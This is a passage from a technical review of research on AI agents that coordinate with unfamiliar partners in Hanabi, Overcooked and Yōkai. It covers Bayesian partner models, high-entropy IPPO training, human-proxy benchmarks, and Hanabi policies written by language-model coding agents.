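*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) applied the posterior to a partner who keeps changing what it does. Its agent, BayesBeliefAgent, plays Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. A language model chooses a skill for the agent, such as chopping or washing up, and ordinary code carries it out step by step. The partner chooses its own skills, which the agent cannot see directly.

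Goel and colleagues found that language models often work out what their partner is doing but fail to act on it. For example, an agent may notice that its partner has started washing up and still keep walking to the sink.

BayesBeliefAgent keeps a posterior $b_t(\psi)$ over the partner's current skill $\psi$ and updates it without using the language model:

$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l=t'+1}^{t} \pi_{\text{low}}(a^j_l \mid \psi).$$

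The product covers only the steps since $t'$, when the partner finished its last skill, up to a fixed maximum, so old evidence cannot accumulate as it does in the example of the prompter who becomes a saver. The prior $b_{t'}$ for each skill is proportional to one plus the number of times the partner has completed it. With six skills, if the partner has plated three times and washed up once, the prior is 0.4 for plating, 0.2 for washing up and 0.1 for each of the others. Because how the partner carries out a skill is unknown, the agent uses its own controller $\pi_{\text{low}}$ as a stand-in.

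The agent also uses the posterior to decide when to change its own plan. Before each update, it checks how likely the partner's latest actions were under the skill it considered most probable. If they were very unlikely, and the earlier estimate was confident and stable, the agent stops what it is doing and asks the language model for a new skill. The check must come first because the update may shift the posterior to a skill that explains the new actions.

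Goel and colleagues tested the agent in three kitchen layouts with 12 partners in three groups, each group preferring different parts of the job. They mainly compared it with ProAgent, which uses a language model to plan and to guess the partner's intentions. The table gives averages over the three groups. The gap rate is the share of decisions in which the agent correctly infers its partner's skill but chooses or continues a skill that doesn't fit.

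| Layout | Agent | Partner's skill identified correctly | Gap rate | Both doing the same job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | ProAgent | 78% | 41% | 30% |
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 20% | 15% |
| Ring | ProAgent | 71% | 38% | 30% |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 71% | 28% | 23% |
| Forced Coordination | ProAgent | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Forced Coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 61% | 42% | 37% |

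The improvement comes from using the Bayesian estimate of the partner's skill to interrupt an outdated plan. The language model identifies the skill at least as well as the Bayesian calculation does. In the Open layout with partners who prefer plating and washing up, the full agent averaged a reward of 1,533. The average was 1,405 when the posterior only triggered new plans, 1,190 when it only appeared in the language model's instructions, and 1,080 when it was not used. The standard deviations are above 400, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the ranking was the same in that layout with partners who preferred fetching ingredients.

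Replanning every ten steps gave similar results with the same plating and washing partners. It earned 1,490 but needed 43 new plans per game, compared with two for BayesBeliefAgent. In this setting, the posterior mainly reduced the number of calls to the language model.

Goel and colleagues also compared their agent with two trained by reinforcement learning, GAMMA and TALENTS. GAMMA trains with a wide variety of generated partners. TALENTS also adapts to a learned representation of its partner's strategy. The table shows average rewards, with both language-model agents using GPT-4o.

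| Layout | Partners prefer | ProAgent | BayesBeliefAgent | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plating, washing up | 732 | 1,533 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open | Chopping, potting | 388 | 337 | 360 | 398 |
| Open | Fetching ingredients | 549 | 1,420 | 692 | 1,101 |
| Ring | Plating, washing up | 313 | 663 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring | Chopping, potting | 161 | 231 | 649 | 935 |
| Ring | Fetching ingredients | 271 | 506 | 864 | 1,237 |
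| Forced Coordination | Plating, washing up | 0 | 14 | 46 | 53 |
| Forced Coordination | Chopping, potting | 0 | 9 | 64 | 34 |
| Forced Coordination | Fetching ingredients | 9 | 18 | 54 | 38 |

BayesBeliefAgent beats ProAgent in eight of the nine settings, but GAMMA and TALENTS each beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven. GAMMA's advantage suggests that practice with many partners helps more here than adding a posterior to a planner that has had no such practice. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the reinforcement learning agents trained in the game itself. Goel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the language model's planning. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 made little difference to BayesBeliefAgent's rewards, which rose in some settings and fell in others.

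## 2025 to 2026: high-entropy training without explicit beliefs

Off-Belief Learning (OBL) and the partner models of the last section add something to the learning agent, such as a belief network or a posterior over partners. In work first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Forkel and colleagues changed only one setting of an ordinary training program. Separately trained Hanabi agents then played together almost as well as copies of one agent do.

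The program is independent PPO (IPPO), the version of PPO in which each agent learns only from its own observations. Like most such programs, it gives a policy a bonus for keeping its actions random. Randomness is measured by the entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when it takes all actions equally often. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Forkel and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 and, after training, used greedy play, in which each agent takes its most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

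### Where training comes to rest

IPPO changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J_{SP}(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first term pulls towards a higher score and the second towards randomness. Consider a tabular policy, which stores a separate number for every action after every possible history. For such a policy the two pulls balance exactly when

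$$\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i) \propto \exp\big(Q^i(a \mid \tau^i)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $Q^i(a \mid \tau^i)$ is the average reward still to come if agent $i$ takes action $a$ now and everyone then follows the current policy.

OBL's formula has the same form, with a temperature in place of $\alpha$, but OBL computes the belief inside $Q$ as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had taken all past actions. High-entropy training uses the correct belief for the team's own behaviour, so a code could in principle reinforce itself as it does in self-play. A large $\alpha$ prevents this by keeping behaviour close to random. The actions of a nearly random partner reveal little beyond grounded information, so an accidental code adds too little reward to be reinforced.

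### The theorem

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite entropy threshold above which training converges to the same policy from every starting point. This policy respects every symmetry of the game. Runs with different random seeds therefore learn the same policy, so their cross-play score equals their self-play score.

The proof first divides the training signal by $\alpha$, which gives the reward term weight $1/\alpha$. If that weight were zero, only the entropy term would remain, and training would settle on the uniformly random policy. This resting point is stable, meaning that training that starts nearby returns to it. A small reward term shifts the point slightly but cannot create a second one nearby. Training that starts far away also ends up near this point, because rewards in a finite game are bounded and, with a large enough $\alpha$, cannot hold any action's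 probability far from uniform.

Because there is only one resting policy, it must be symmetric. Renaming the colours in it also gives a resting policy, since renaming does not change the game, so the renamed policy must be the same as the original. Unlike Other-Play, this approach does not require a list of the game's symmetries.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover any of the experiments. Nobody can store a table of all Hanabi histories, and a neural network shares its parameters between histories. The proof also treats training as a smooth movement along the exact gradient, while actual training takes finite steps based on noisy estimates. An earlier version of the theorem included noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. They still conjecture that the theorem holds with noisy steps.

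The kind of entropy bonus also matters. The IPPO bonus rewards randomness only in the current decision, while some algorithms also reward an agent for reaching situations in which it can act randomly later. Suppose that, in the three-action game, earning 2 led to a second round with ten meaningless actions. Those algorithms would then give agents an extra incentive to settle on one of the two arbitrary conventions, and a higher entropy coefficient would strengthen that incentive.

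### The threshold in the three-action game

Forkel and colleagues trained agents on the three-action game with coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4. The threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2, and solving the balance equation for this game puts it at about 1.10. The same equation gives the probabilities on either side:

| Entropy coefficient | First action | Second action | Third action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
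| 1.0 | 48% | 11% | 41% | first |
| 1.2 | 28% | 28% | 44% | third |

At 1.0 there is also a mirror-image solution that favours the second action, and each run converges to one of the two. At 1.2 only the balanced solution remains.

The agents trained at 1.2 still choose one of the two risky actions more than half the time. They average only 0.69 if they keep sampling their actions, but the full 1 if they play greedily. The balance equation shows why greedy play works in general. More valuable actions are more probable, so the most probable action also has the highest $Q$. However, $Q$ measures an action's value with a partner who keeps acting randomly, so greedy play is right only if the best action with a noisy partner is also the best with a competent one.

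### Results in Hanabi

For two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained four agents at each of ten entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 and found the best cross-play at 0.05. Because picking the best setting biases the result upward, they trained new agents at 0.05. Each run took 10 billion steps. They also trained their own version of OBL, up to level 6 with two players and level 4 with three.

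One of their networks uses the same public-private design as OBL, in which the recurrent part receives only public information, so it is the fairer comparison. The table gives greedy self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. High entropy means an entropy coefficient of 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, coefficient 0.01 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
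| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| IPPO, high entropy, public-private | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| OBL | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |

With two players, the higher entropy coefficient lowers the self-play score by 0.03 points and raises the cross-play score by nine. With four, it raises the score from complete failure to above 24. The advantage over OBL is small, about 0.15 points with two players and 0.08 with three, but OBL's six levels used 3.5 times as many training steps.

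The standard errors of the high-entropy scores are mostly 0.02 to 0.03. These are somewhat too small because, as Forkel and colleagues point out, each agent plays with several others, so the pairings are not independent. At low entropy, the average of four runs depends heavily on chance. Another set of runs at an entropy coefficient of 0.01, with the same type of network and nominally the same settings, averaged 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 for the first set. At 0.05, the two sets averaged 24.45 and 24.48.

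The coefficient also interacts with other settings. One of them, $\lambda$, controls how far training relies on a second network's estimate of the remaining score (low values) and how far on the rewards that actually followed (high values). These are two-player scores at a coefficient of 0.05:

| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.80 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.90 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
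| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.00 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Forkel and colleagues attribute the failures at low $\lambda$ to errors in the second network. If that network happens to overvalue one colour, the policy learns to treat that colour differently. With $\lambda$ at 1.00, the runs all learn the same policy, but it performs poorly.

Networks without memory needed a much higher entropy coefficient than networks with memory before agents from separate training runs could play together. They see only the latest observation, and Forkel and colleagues suggest that they rely on more specialised conventions to communicate. Agents trained at different coefficients cooperated almost perfectly when both coefficients were high and close together.

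### Which claims against the network alone survive

The Hanabi result counters the claim that self-play produces conventions strangers cannot read, but only when the stranger is an agent from another run of the same program. The agents still use conventions. They score about 3.5 points more than the level-1 OBL agents, which take every action at face value.

Exploration noise hides what actions mean, as Hu and Foerster's calculation for SAD showed, but in Hanabi this is useful because it weakens arbitrary codes. The conventions that remain still allow a score of 24.48, about as high as the policy network of Ataraxos scores before search.

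The result has little bearing on the other two claims. Training took ten billion steps, so it provides little evidence about whether useful conventions are hard to discover with less practice. A high score shows that the hidden state is good enough to play well, but not that it holds an accurate belief. Searching with hands sampled from a learned belief still added 0.2 points to Ataraxos's two-player average.

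### When the noise destroys the best policy

Hanabi may be a favourable case for high-entropy training. Forkel and colleagues give a counterexample by slightly changing the rewards in the game with the pet. Alice loses 3 instead of 5 for removing the barrier, and Bob earns 1 instead of 0.5 if he declines to guess. The best policy without a code is to remove the barrier, for a total of 7. Agents trained at entropy coefficients of 8.1 to 8.5 all found it. At 7.5 to 7.9, Alice still removed the barrier, but Bob had kept a leftover code for the light and guessed when he saw it.

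If removing the barrier instead reduces the reward by 8, the best policy without a code earns 2, but high-entropy training does not find it. At a coefficient of 8.3, according to the balance equation, Bob guesses correctly only 70% of the time even when he can see the pet, and he earns 6.6 on average. Removing the barrier is then worth $6.6 - 8 = -1.4$ to Alice, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. Bob would guess reliably enough for Alice to remove the barrier only at a coefficient of about 4 or below, where the agents develop codes for the light.

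An explicit belief would help here. OBL with a random $\pi_0$ treats the light as meaningless but assumes Bob will act competently from now on, so Alice would remove the barrier and earn 2. High-entropy training can make past actions uninformative only by making future actions unreliable too.

OBL does no better in another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, in which two players earn 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. The third action is the only safe one, but a nearly random partner is equally likely to choose any of the three, so the first two look better. Greedy agents pick one of those two at random and average 1.5. OBL's second player makes the same mistake because it assumes that the first player acted at random. Treating the two symmetrical actions alike doesn't lead an agent to avoid them.

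### Overcooked

In the standard Overcooked kitchens, cross-play scores rose towards self-play scores as the entropy coefficient increased, and in some layouts greedy cross-play scores kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50. Agents that acted greedily also scored much higher than agents that kept acting randomly.

The Overcooked results are weaker evidence than they seem, because high entropy may have helped by leading agents into a wider range of positions, without changing any conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) traces most failures with new partners in the original game to poor state coverage, meaning that unfamiliar partners lead the agent into positions it never saw in training. Mixing such positions into training removed much of the problem.

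### Yōkai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns the card game Yōkai into a harder benchmark, because agents from separate training runs had come to score almost perfectly together in Hanabi. The players must move face-down cards until all cards of each colour are connected. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places one on a card. A hint card can show several colours, and a player may place it on a card that has none of them.

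A player may also end the game instead of taking a turn. In the two-player version with nine cards in three colours, a team that uses every hint correctly earns 4 points, while a team that ends early with the cards in order can earn up to 20. A team that ends too early loses the game and a point or more. Players therefore must infer the colours of cards they have never seen from what their partner moved.

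Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents for each setting and showed them the colours of all cards they had already looked at, so that memory would not limit the scores. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 / 1.6 | 7.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 7.5 / 4.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 3.0 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
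| OBL, level 5 | 4.8 / 2.5 | – | – |

High entropy more than doubles the two-player cross-play score but doesn't close the gap with self-play. With three players, self-play and cross-play scores match only because the agents end the game on the first turn and win about 4% of the time by luck. Forkel and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own two-player sweep, where the gap closed only at entropy coefficients too high for the agents to learn to play. Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games without the program helping them remember cards.

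OBL, the explicit-belief method, did worse still. Its belief network has to treat hints as unreliable evidence, and each imagined game must run for eight steps, instead of two in Hanabi, before the same player acts again. OBL's self-play scores rose from level 1 to level 5, but its cross-play scores hardly changed, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues could not explain why. Other-Play did best, but it needed the right symmetries and a fairly high coefficient. Renaming colours alone gave a cross-play score of 2.1, while rotating the board alone gave 4.8, the same as using both. With the coefficient at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the full method scored 1.1.

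Experiments with Yōkai also provide evidence about agents' internal beliefs, which the Hanabi experiments lack. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the card colours from each agent's hidden state. The classifiers did better than chance when the agent played with its own copy and consistently worse when it played with a stranger. Agents also made worse decisions about ending the game when they played with strangers. High-entropy agents that ended early won 99% of those games with a copy and 69% with a stranger, while Other-Play agents won 93% and 83%.

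Explicit beliefs can also come from ordinary code. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) includes a program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote for the 16-card version of Yōkai. The program updates its beliefs when its partner moves cards and uses those beliefs to choose which cards to look at and move.

### Nothing to agree on

In some games, strangers have no way to coordinate, however they train. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) designed the Card Alignment Game to show this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players have five cards to choose from. They first have seven steps to point at cards, but neither sees where the other points. Each then chooses a card, and they earn 1 if they choose the same one.

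Ordinary IPPO agents agree on a card with their own copies but do no better than chance with separately trained agents. Benintendi and colleagues raised the entropy coefficient as far as 100,000 without getting cross-play above chance. Chance is the best that any policy can achieve in this game without a prior agreement, so by the theorem, self-play should also fall to chance. But greedy self-play stayed above chance at every coefficient, probably because a neural network never gives five equivalent actions exactly equal probabilities. Greedy play turns an agent's tiny, accidental preference into a fixed choice that only its copies share.

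Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, adds the missing information by giving each agent a map of where its partner's network is attending. Training also encourages both agents to attend to the same objects. MATE agents averaged 0.87 with copies of themselves and 0.82 with unfamiliar partners. Without the partner's map, their scores fell to the level of Other-Play. The gain comes from a new channel between the agents, so it doesn't show that high-entropy agents used their observations poorly.

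The method's lead was smaller in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. The other has to infer it, for instance from the ingredients its partner carries.

| Agent | Cross-play reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-Play | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 125.3 | 14.4 |
| MATE | 132.2 | 3.0 |

High-entropy training performed within the margin of error of MATE here, but its results were unstable. The entropy coefficient with the highest self-play reward (208.6) averaged 120.6 in cross-play, with a standard error of 51.2.

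### Different programs, same method

All of these cross-play scores come from runs of a single program, but zero-shot coordination aims for cooperation between independently built agents. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether agreement between seeds holds when the implementation changes. They used Other-Play with IPPO in two-player Yōkai and varied details that developers tend to choose differently, including the network type, entropy coefficient, $\lambda$, learning-rate schedule and weight initialisation.

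This gave 22 implementations with eight runs each, or 176 agents. Wolski and colleagues discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 in self-play. Among the other 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94), so there is no sign of a gap.

The 22 versions are variations on one program, so they probably differ less than programs written by separate teams. Wolski and colleagues also did not test high-entropy IPPO or Hanabi, and the Hanabi results give some reason for caution about both. With a coefficient of 0.05, changing $\lambda$ from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the self-play score slightly but cut cross-play between runs by more than eight points. A developer who chose between these settings by self-play alone would therefore pick 0.80, which has the lower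 cross-play score.

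## 2025 to 2026: tests with human-like partners

Wolski and colleagues changed details of the program but kept the training method the same. A human partner shares neither the agent's program nor its training method. In a comparison from November 2026, high-entropy IPPO agents averaged 24.43 points in two-player Hanabi when paired with agents from other training runs, but 11.64 when paired with agents that imitate human players.

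Cross-play between runs shows whether an algorithm reliably arrives at the same policy, but that policy can still be strange to people. In the extreme case, a developer could fix the random seed, so that every run produced an identical agent and the cross-play score equalled the self-play score, whatever conventions the agent had learned. High-entropy training does better, since it removes conventions that treat the interchangeable colours differently. But it can still produce strange conventions that treat all colours alike, such as one Other-Play agent's rule that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". Human conventions also mostly treat the colours alike, and nothing in the training favours them over other conventions that do.

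### Proxies for human players

Testing with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with human proxies, agents that learned from records of human play. The records cover 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players were skilled, averaging 23.09 points in the two-player games.

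A recurrent network first learned to predict each human move from what the player had seen so far. An imitation network like this plays badly on its own because its mistakes lead to positions that rarely occur in the records. The two networks for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games, and the two for three-player games scored zero in 76% and 66%.

Each network then continued training in self-play with IPPO, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. Training minimised

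$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}}(\theta) + w\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid \tau^i)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau^i)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}}$ is the usual training loss, $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the imitation network and $\pi_\theta$ is the proxy. The second term grows when the proxy gives low probability to moves that the imitation network considers likely. With a weight $w$ of 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other, they averaged 22.55 and 22.97 with their own copies and almost never scored zero.

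The proxies stayed fairly close to human play. In games held back from training, they predicted 63% of human moves, three and eight percentage points less than the networks they started from. They gave hints about as often as people do and knew about as much about the cards they played. When Dizdarević and colleagues set the weight to zero, self-play scores collapsed early in training, and the resulting agents played poorly with the proxies. The team did not have people play with the proxies, which they consider the ultimate test.

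Developers cannot download the proxies. They register an experiment and get 1,000 games through an online service, and they may train on 3,079 published human games. These are the first two-player results:

| Agent | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation network | 19.41 |
| Best response to a population of IPPO agents | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
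| Same method as the proxies, published games only | 12.76 |
| IPPO | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions in its instructions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Imitation network alone, published games only | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which interprets past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, ranked first without using any human games. A best response to an imitation network trained on all the records scored 22.59, close to the proxies' own score of 22.76. That agent computes no belief about its partner, so with enough data a network can adapt to human conventions implicitly. It can do this without playing like a person, since both best responses to imitation networks predicted human moves far worse than the imitation networks did.

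DeepSeek-R1, a language model not specially trained for Hanabi, had the highest three-player score, 14.62, of the agents limited to the published games. However, it played only 100 games, and Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of OBL to test.

### Conventions on paper

All the recorded players followed conventions that they could have read beforehand. The H-Group, a group of Hanabi players formed in February 2016, publishes its conventions online, and its members agree on them at the start of a game. Two strangers who have read them can therefore cooperate without having trained together. Players at different levels use different parts of the conventions and often mix them.

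In the first level, every hint has one card as its focus. A player normally discards the chop, which is the oldest card that no hint has pointed to. If a hint points to the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise the focus is the newest of the cards that the hint points to for the first time. A hint whose focus is not the chop means that the partner should play the focus card, immediately or once the cards below it are on the table. A hint on the chop can also mean that the partner should keep it, for example because it is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card.

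Suppose the piles have reached red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and the player's partner hints that only the player's second-oldest card is a 4. If the only 4 the player can see is the one on the yellow pile, nine 4s are unaccounted for and six of them are playable, so the grounded probability that the card is playable is 0.67. Under the convention, the hint means that the card should be played, so it must be a red, green or blue 4 and the probability is 1. The convention takes the place of the partner's policy in Bayes' rule, since it gives this hint probability zero when the card is a yellow or purple 4.

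The Will-Hanabi bot (code repository will-hanabi-bot) is a deterministic, hand-coded program that follows these conventions on hanab.live. Its developers intend it for human partners, and it tolerates some poor moves, but it relies on its partner following the conventions. It averaged 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself in the November 2026 comparison.

### How much people rely on their partner's choices

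*The Convention Gap* measures how much better players do than the literal content of the hints would allow. For every card played, a program computes the exact probability that the play would fail, given the hints and the visible cards but ignoring why the partner chose those hints. The gap is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the computed probability of failure for play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The first term uses the same grounded belief as level-1 OBL, but counts the possible hands exactly instead of sampling them from a network.

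For example, suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. Eight unseen cards fit these hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable. The other five would fail, so $\hat p$ is 5/8. If people who play such cards fail much less often than that, they are getting extra information from their partner's choices.

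The gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player has no outside information, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A simulation of about two million plays under these conditions gave a gap of −0.01 percentage points. The table compares real and simulated games.

| Player | Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
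|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Person | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Person | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Person | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based programs | Rule-based programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| OBL level 1 | Its own copy | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| OBL level 5 | Its own copy | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Full, Intentional and Outer are hand-coded programs from an experiment with 228 people. Outer plays cards it knows to be safe and tells its partner things the partner doesn't yet know. Intentional chooses each hint based on the action it should cause, and Full also interprets the hints it receives this way. People took similar literal risks with all three but failed much more often with Outer. Among people who played with both Full and Outer, the gap averaged 16 points higher with Full, so differences between participants do not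 explain the result.

Human habits can also backfire with program partners. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, 22% of those plays failed with human partners, compared with the 69% expected from the literal information alone. With the three programs, 84% failed, compared with an expected 72%. The people probably read meanings into the programs' moves that were not there.

The OBL results fit the method's design. Level 1 had a gap close to zero, and each higher level played riskier cards and had a larger gap. But each level had only one trained network.

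A positive gap can arise without a shared convention or explicit inference. In one simulation, a program that simply played the hinted card reached a gap of 15.5 points because its partner tended to hint at playable cards. A large gap also doesn't imply good play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15% of the time, while Intentional and Outer almost never took risks or failed. The human data are uneven, since two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. Weighting participants equally lowers the overall gap with the programs from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

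### Strong agents with human-like partners

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, the November 2026 comparison, tests agents with both the proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot. A game in which the team loses its third life scores zero. These are the two-player averages for agents trained by reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
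| IPPO, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL level 4, original version | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| OBL level 6, Forkel and colleagues' version | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy improves scores in cross-play but not with the proxies. The high-entropy agents score two points lower than the low-entropy agents with the proxies, but the standard error of the low-entropy score is 1.54, so the difference may be due to chance. Level-4 OBL agents score eight points higher with the proxies than the high-entropy agents do, perhaps because their conventions developed from literal hints in a few steps and so stayed closer to human habits.

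The OBL version with the better cross-play score scored almost five points lower with the proxies. Its extra levels may have added conventions that people don't use, but the two versions also use different networks and training algorithms, so the cause is uncertain. The proxies' self-play score is 23.80 in this comparison and 22.76 in Dizdarević and colleagues' tests, and level-4 OBL's score is 21.04 here and 19.70 there, so scores from the two studies are not exactly comparable.

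None of these agents can play with the Will-Hanabi bot. Its rules about chops and focus are consistent with the game, but nothing in the game makes them preferable to many alternatives.

### Programs written by language models

The same researchers also had coding agents write Hanabi players. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. It receives the rules of the game and has two hours to write a policy as code, run test games and revise it. It cannot see the simulator's source code, use the internet or look at other runs. The researchers tell it to choose the policy most likely to succeed with independently written partners, and to avoid private conventions that work only with its own copy. The agent can measure only self-play, but in some runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 worked around this by writing alternative partners for its own tests.

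The finished program plays without further help from the language model. For each model, the researchers made six programs from scratch, with differently worded instructions, and tested every pair in 1,024 games. In a second version of the Hanabi experiment, the agents also received the H-Group's first-level conventions as text with examples.

| Author of the program | Conventions supplied | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
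|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
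| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The programs score roughly 2 to 6 points lower than the trained networks in self-play. But when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, the best programs come within a point of what the bot scores with a copy of itself. Supplying the conventions raised the score with the bot by 5 to 11 points.

It made little difference with the proxies, and two of the four models scored slightly lower. This is surprising, since the proxies learned from people who use the same collection of conventions. This may be because those people also use conventions beyond the first level, which the programs had not been given.

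Weaker models could not use the text. The self-play scores of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when the programs tried to follow the conventions.

### Beliefs inside the code

Some of these programs calculate explicit beliefs. One that GPT-6 Astra wrote with the conventions keeps a list, for every card, of the identities that the hints and conventions still allow. When a hint could mean either "play" or "keep", it keeps the identities that fit either meaning. It then computes exact probabilities for its whole hand, accounting for how many copies of each card remain. It also tracks what its partner should believe and checks this against the partner's visible cards. If the two disagree, it discards the conclusions it drew from the conventions and goes back to the literal content of the hints, a safeguard that SmartBot lacks.

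A Claude Fable 5.1 program written without the conventions adjusts its trust in its partner. At first it assumes that hints often point to playable cards. If it plays a card for that reason and loses a life, it reduces the extra weight it gives such hints, and after two failures it removes that extra weight entirely. This is a very crude substitute for a posterior over partner types.

The researchers suggest that the programs score lower than trained networks because it is hard to write code for belief updates that depend on a long history of play. A recurrent network can learn to track that history over billions of steps. They did not test this explanation directly, for example by measuring the accuracy of the programs' beliefs. Astra's program counts cards exactly, so any weakness in its beliefs must come from how it interprets the partner's moves, for which it has only a few rules. The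 programs may also choose worse moves even when their beliefs are good enough.

To combine the two approaches, the researchers trained a recurrent network to maximise

$$J_{SP}(\pi_\theta) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta^i(a^i_{\text{code}} \mid \tau^i)\big],$$

where $a^i_{\text{code}}$ is the move that the written program would choose in the same position and $w$ is 0.2. The second term rewards the network for giving that move a high probability. The training method is otherwise high-entropy IPPO.

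| Hybrid | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| From Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The hybrids score highest with both human-like partners, and they score higher with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself. They beat plain high-entropy IPPO by almost ten points with the proxies and by about 17 with the bot. Their self-play score drops by only 0.2, so human conventions barely lower the score of a strong two-player team.

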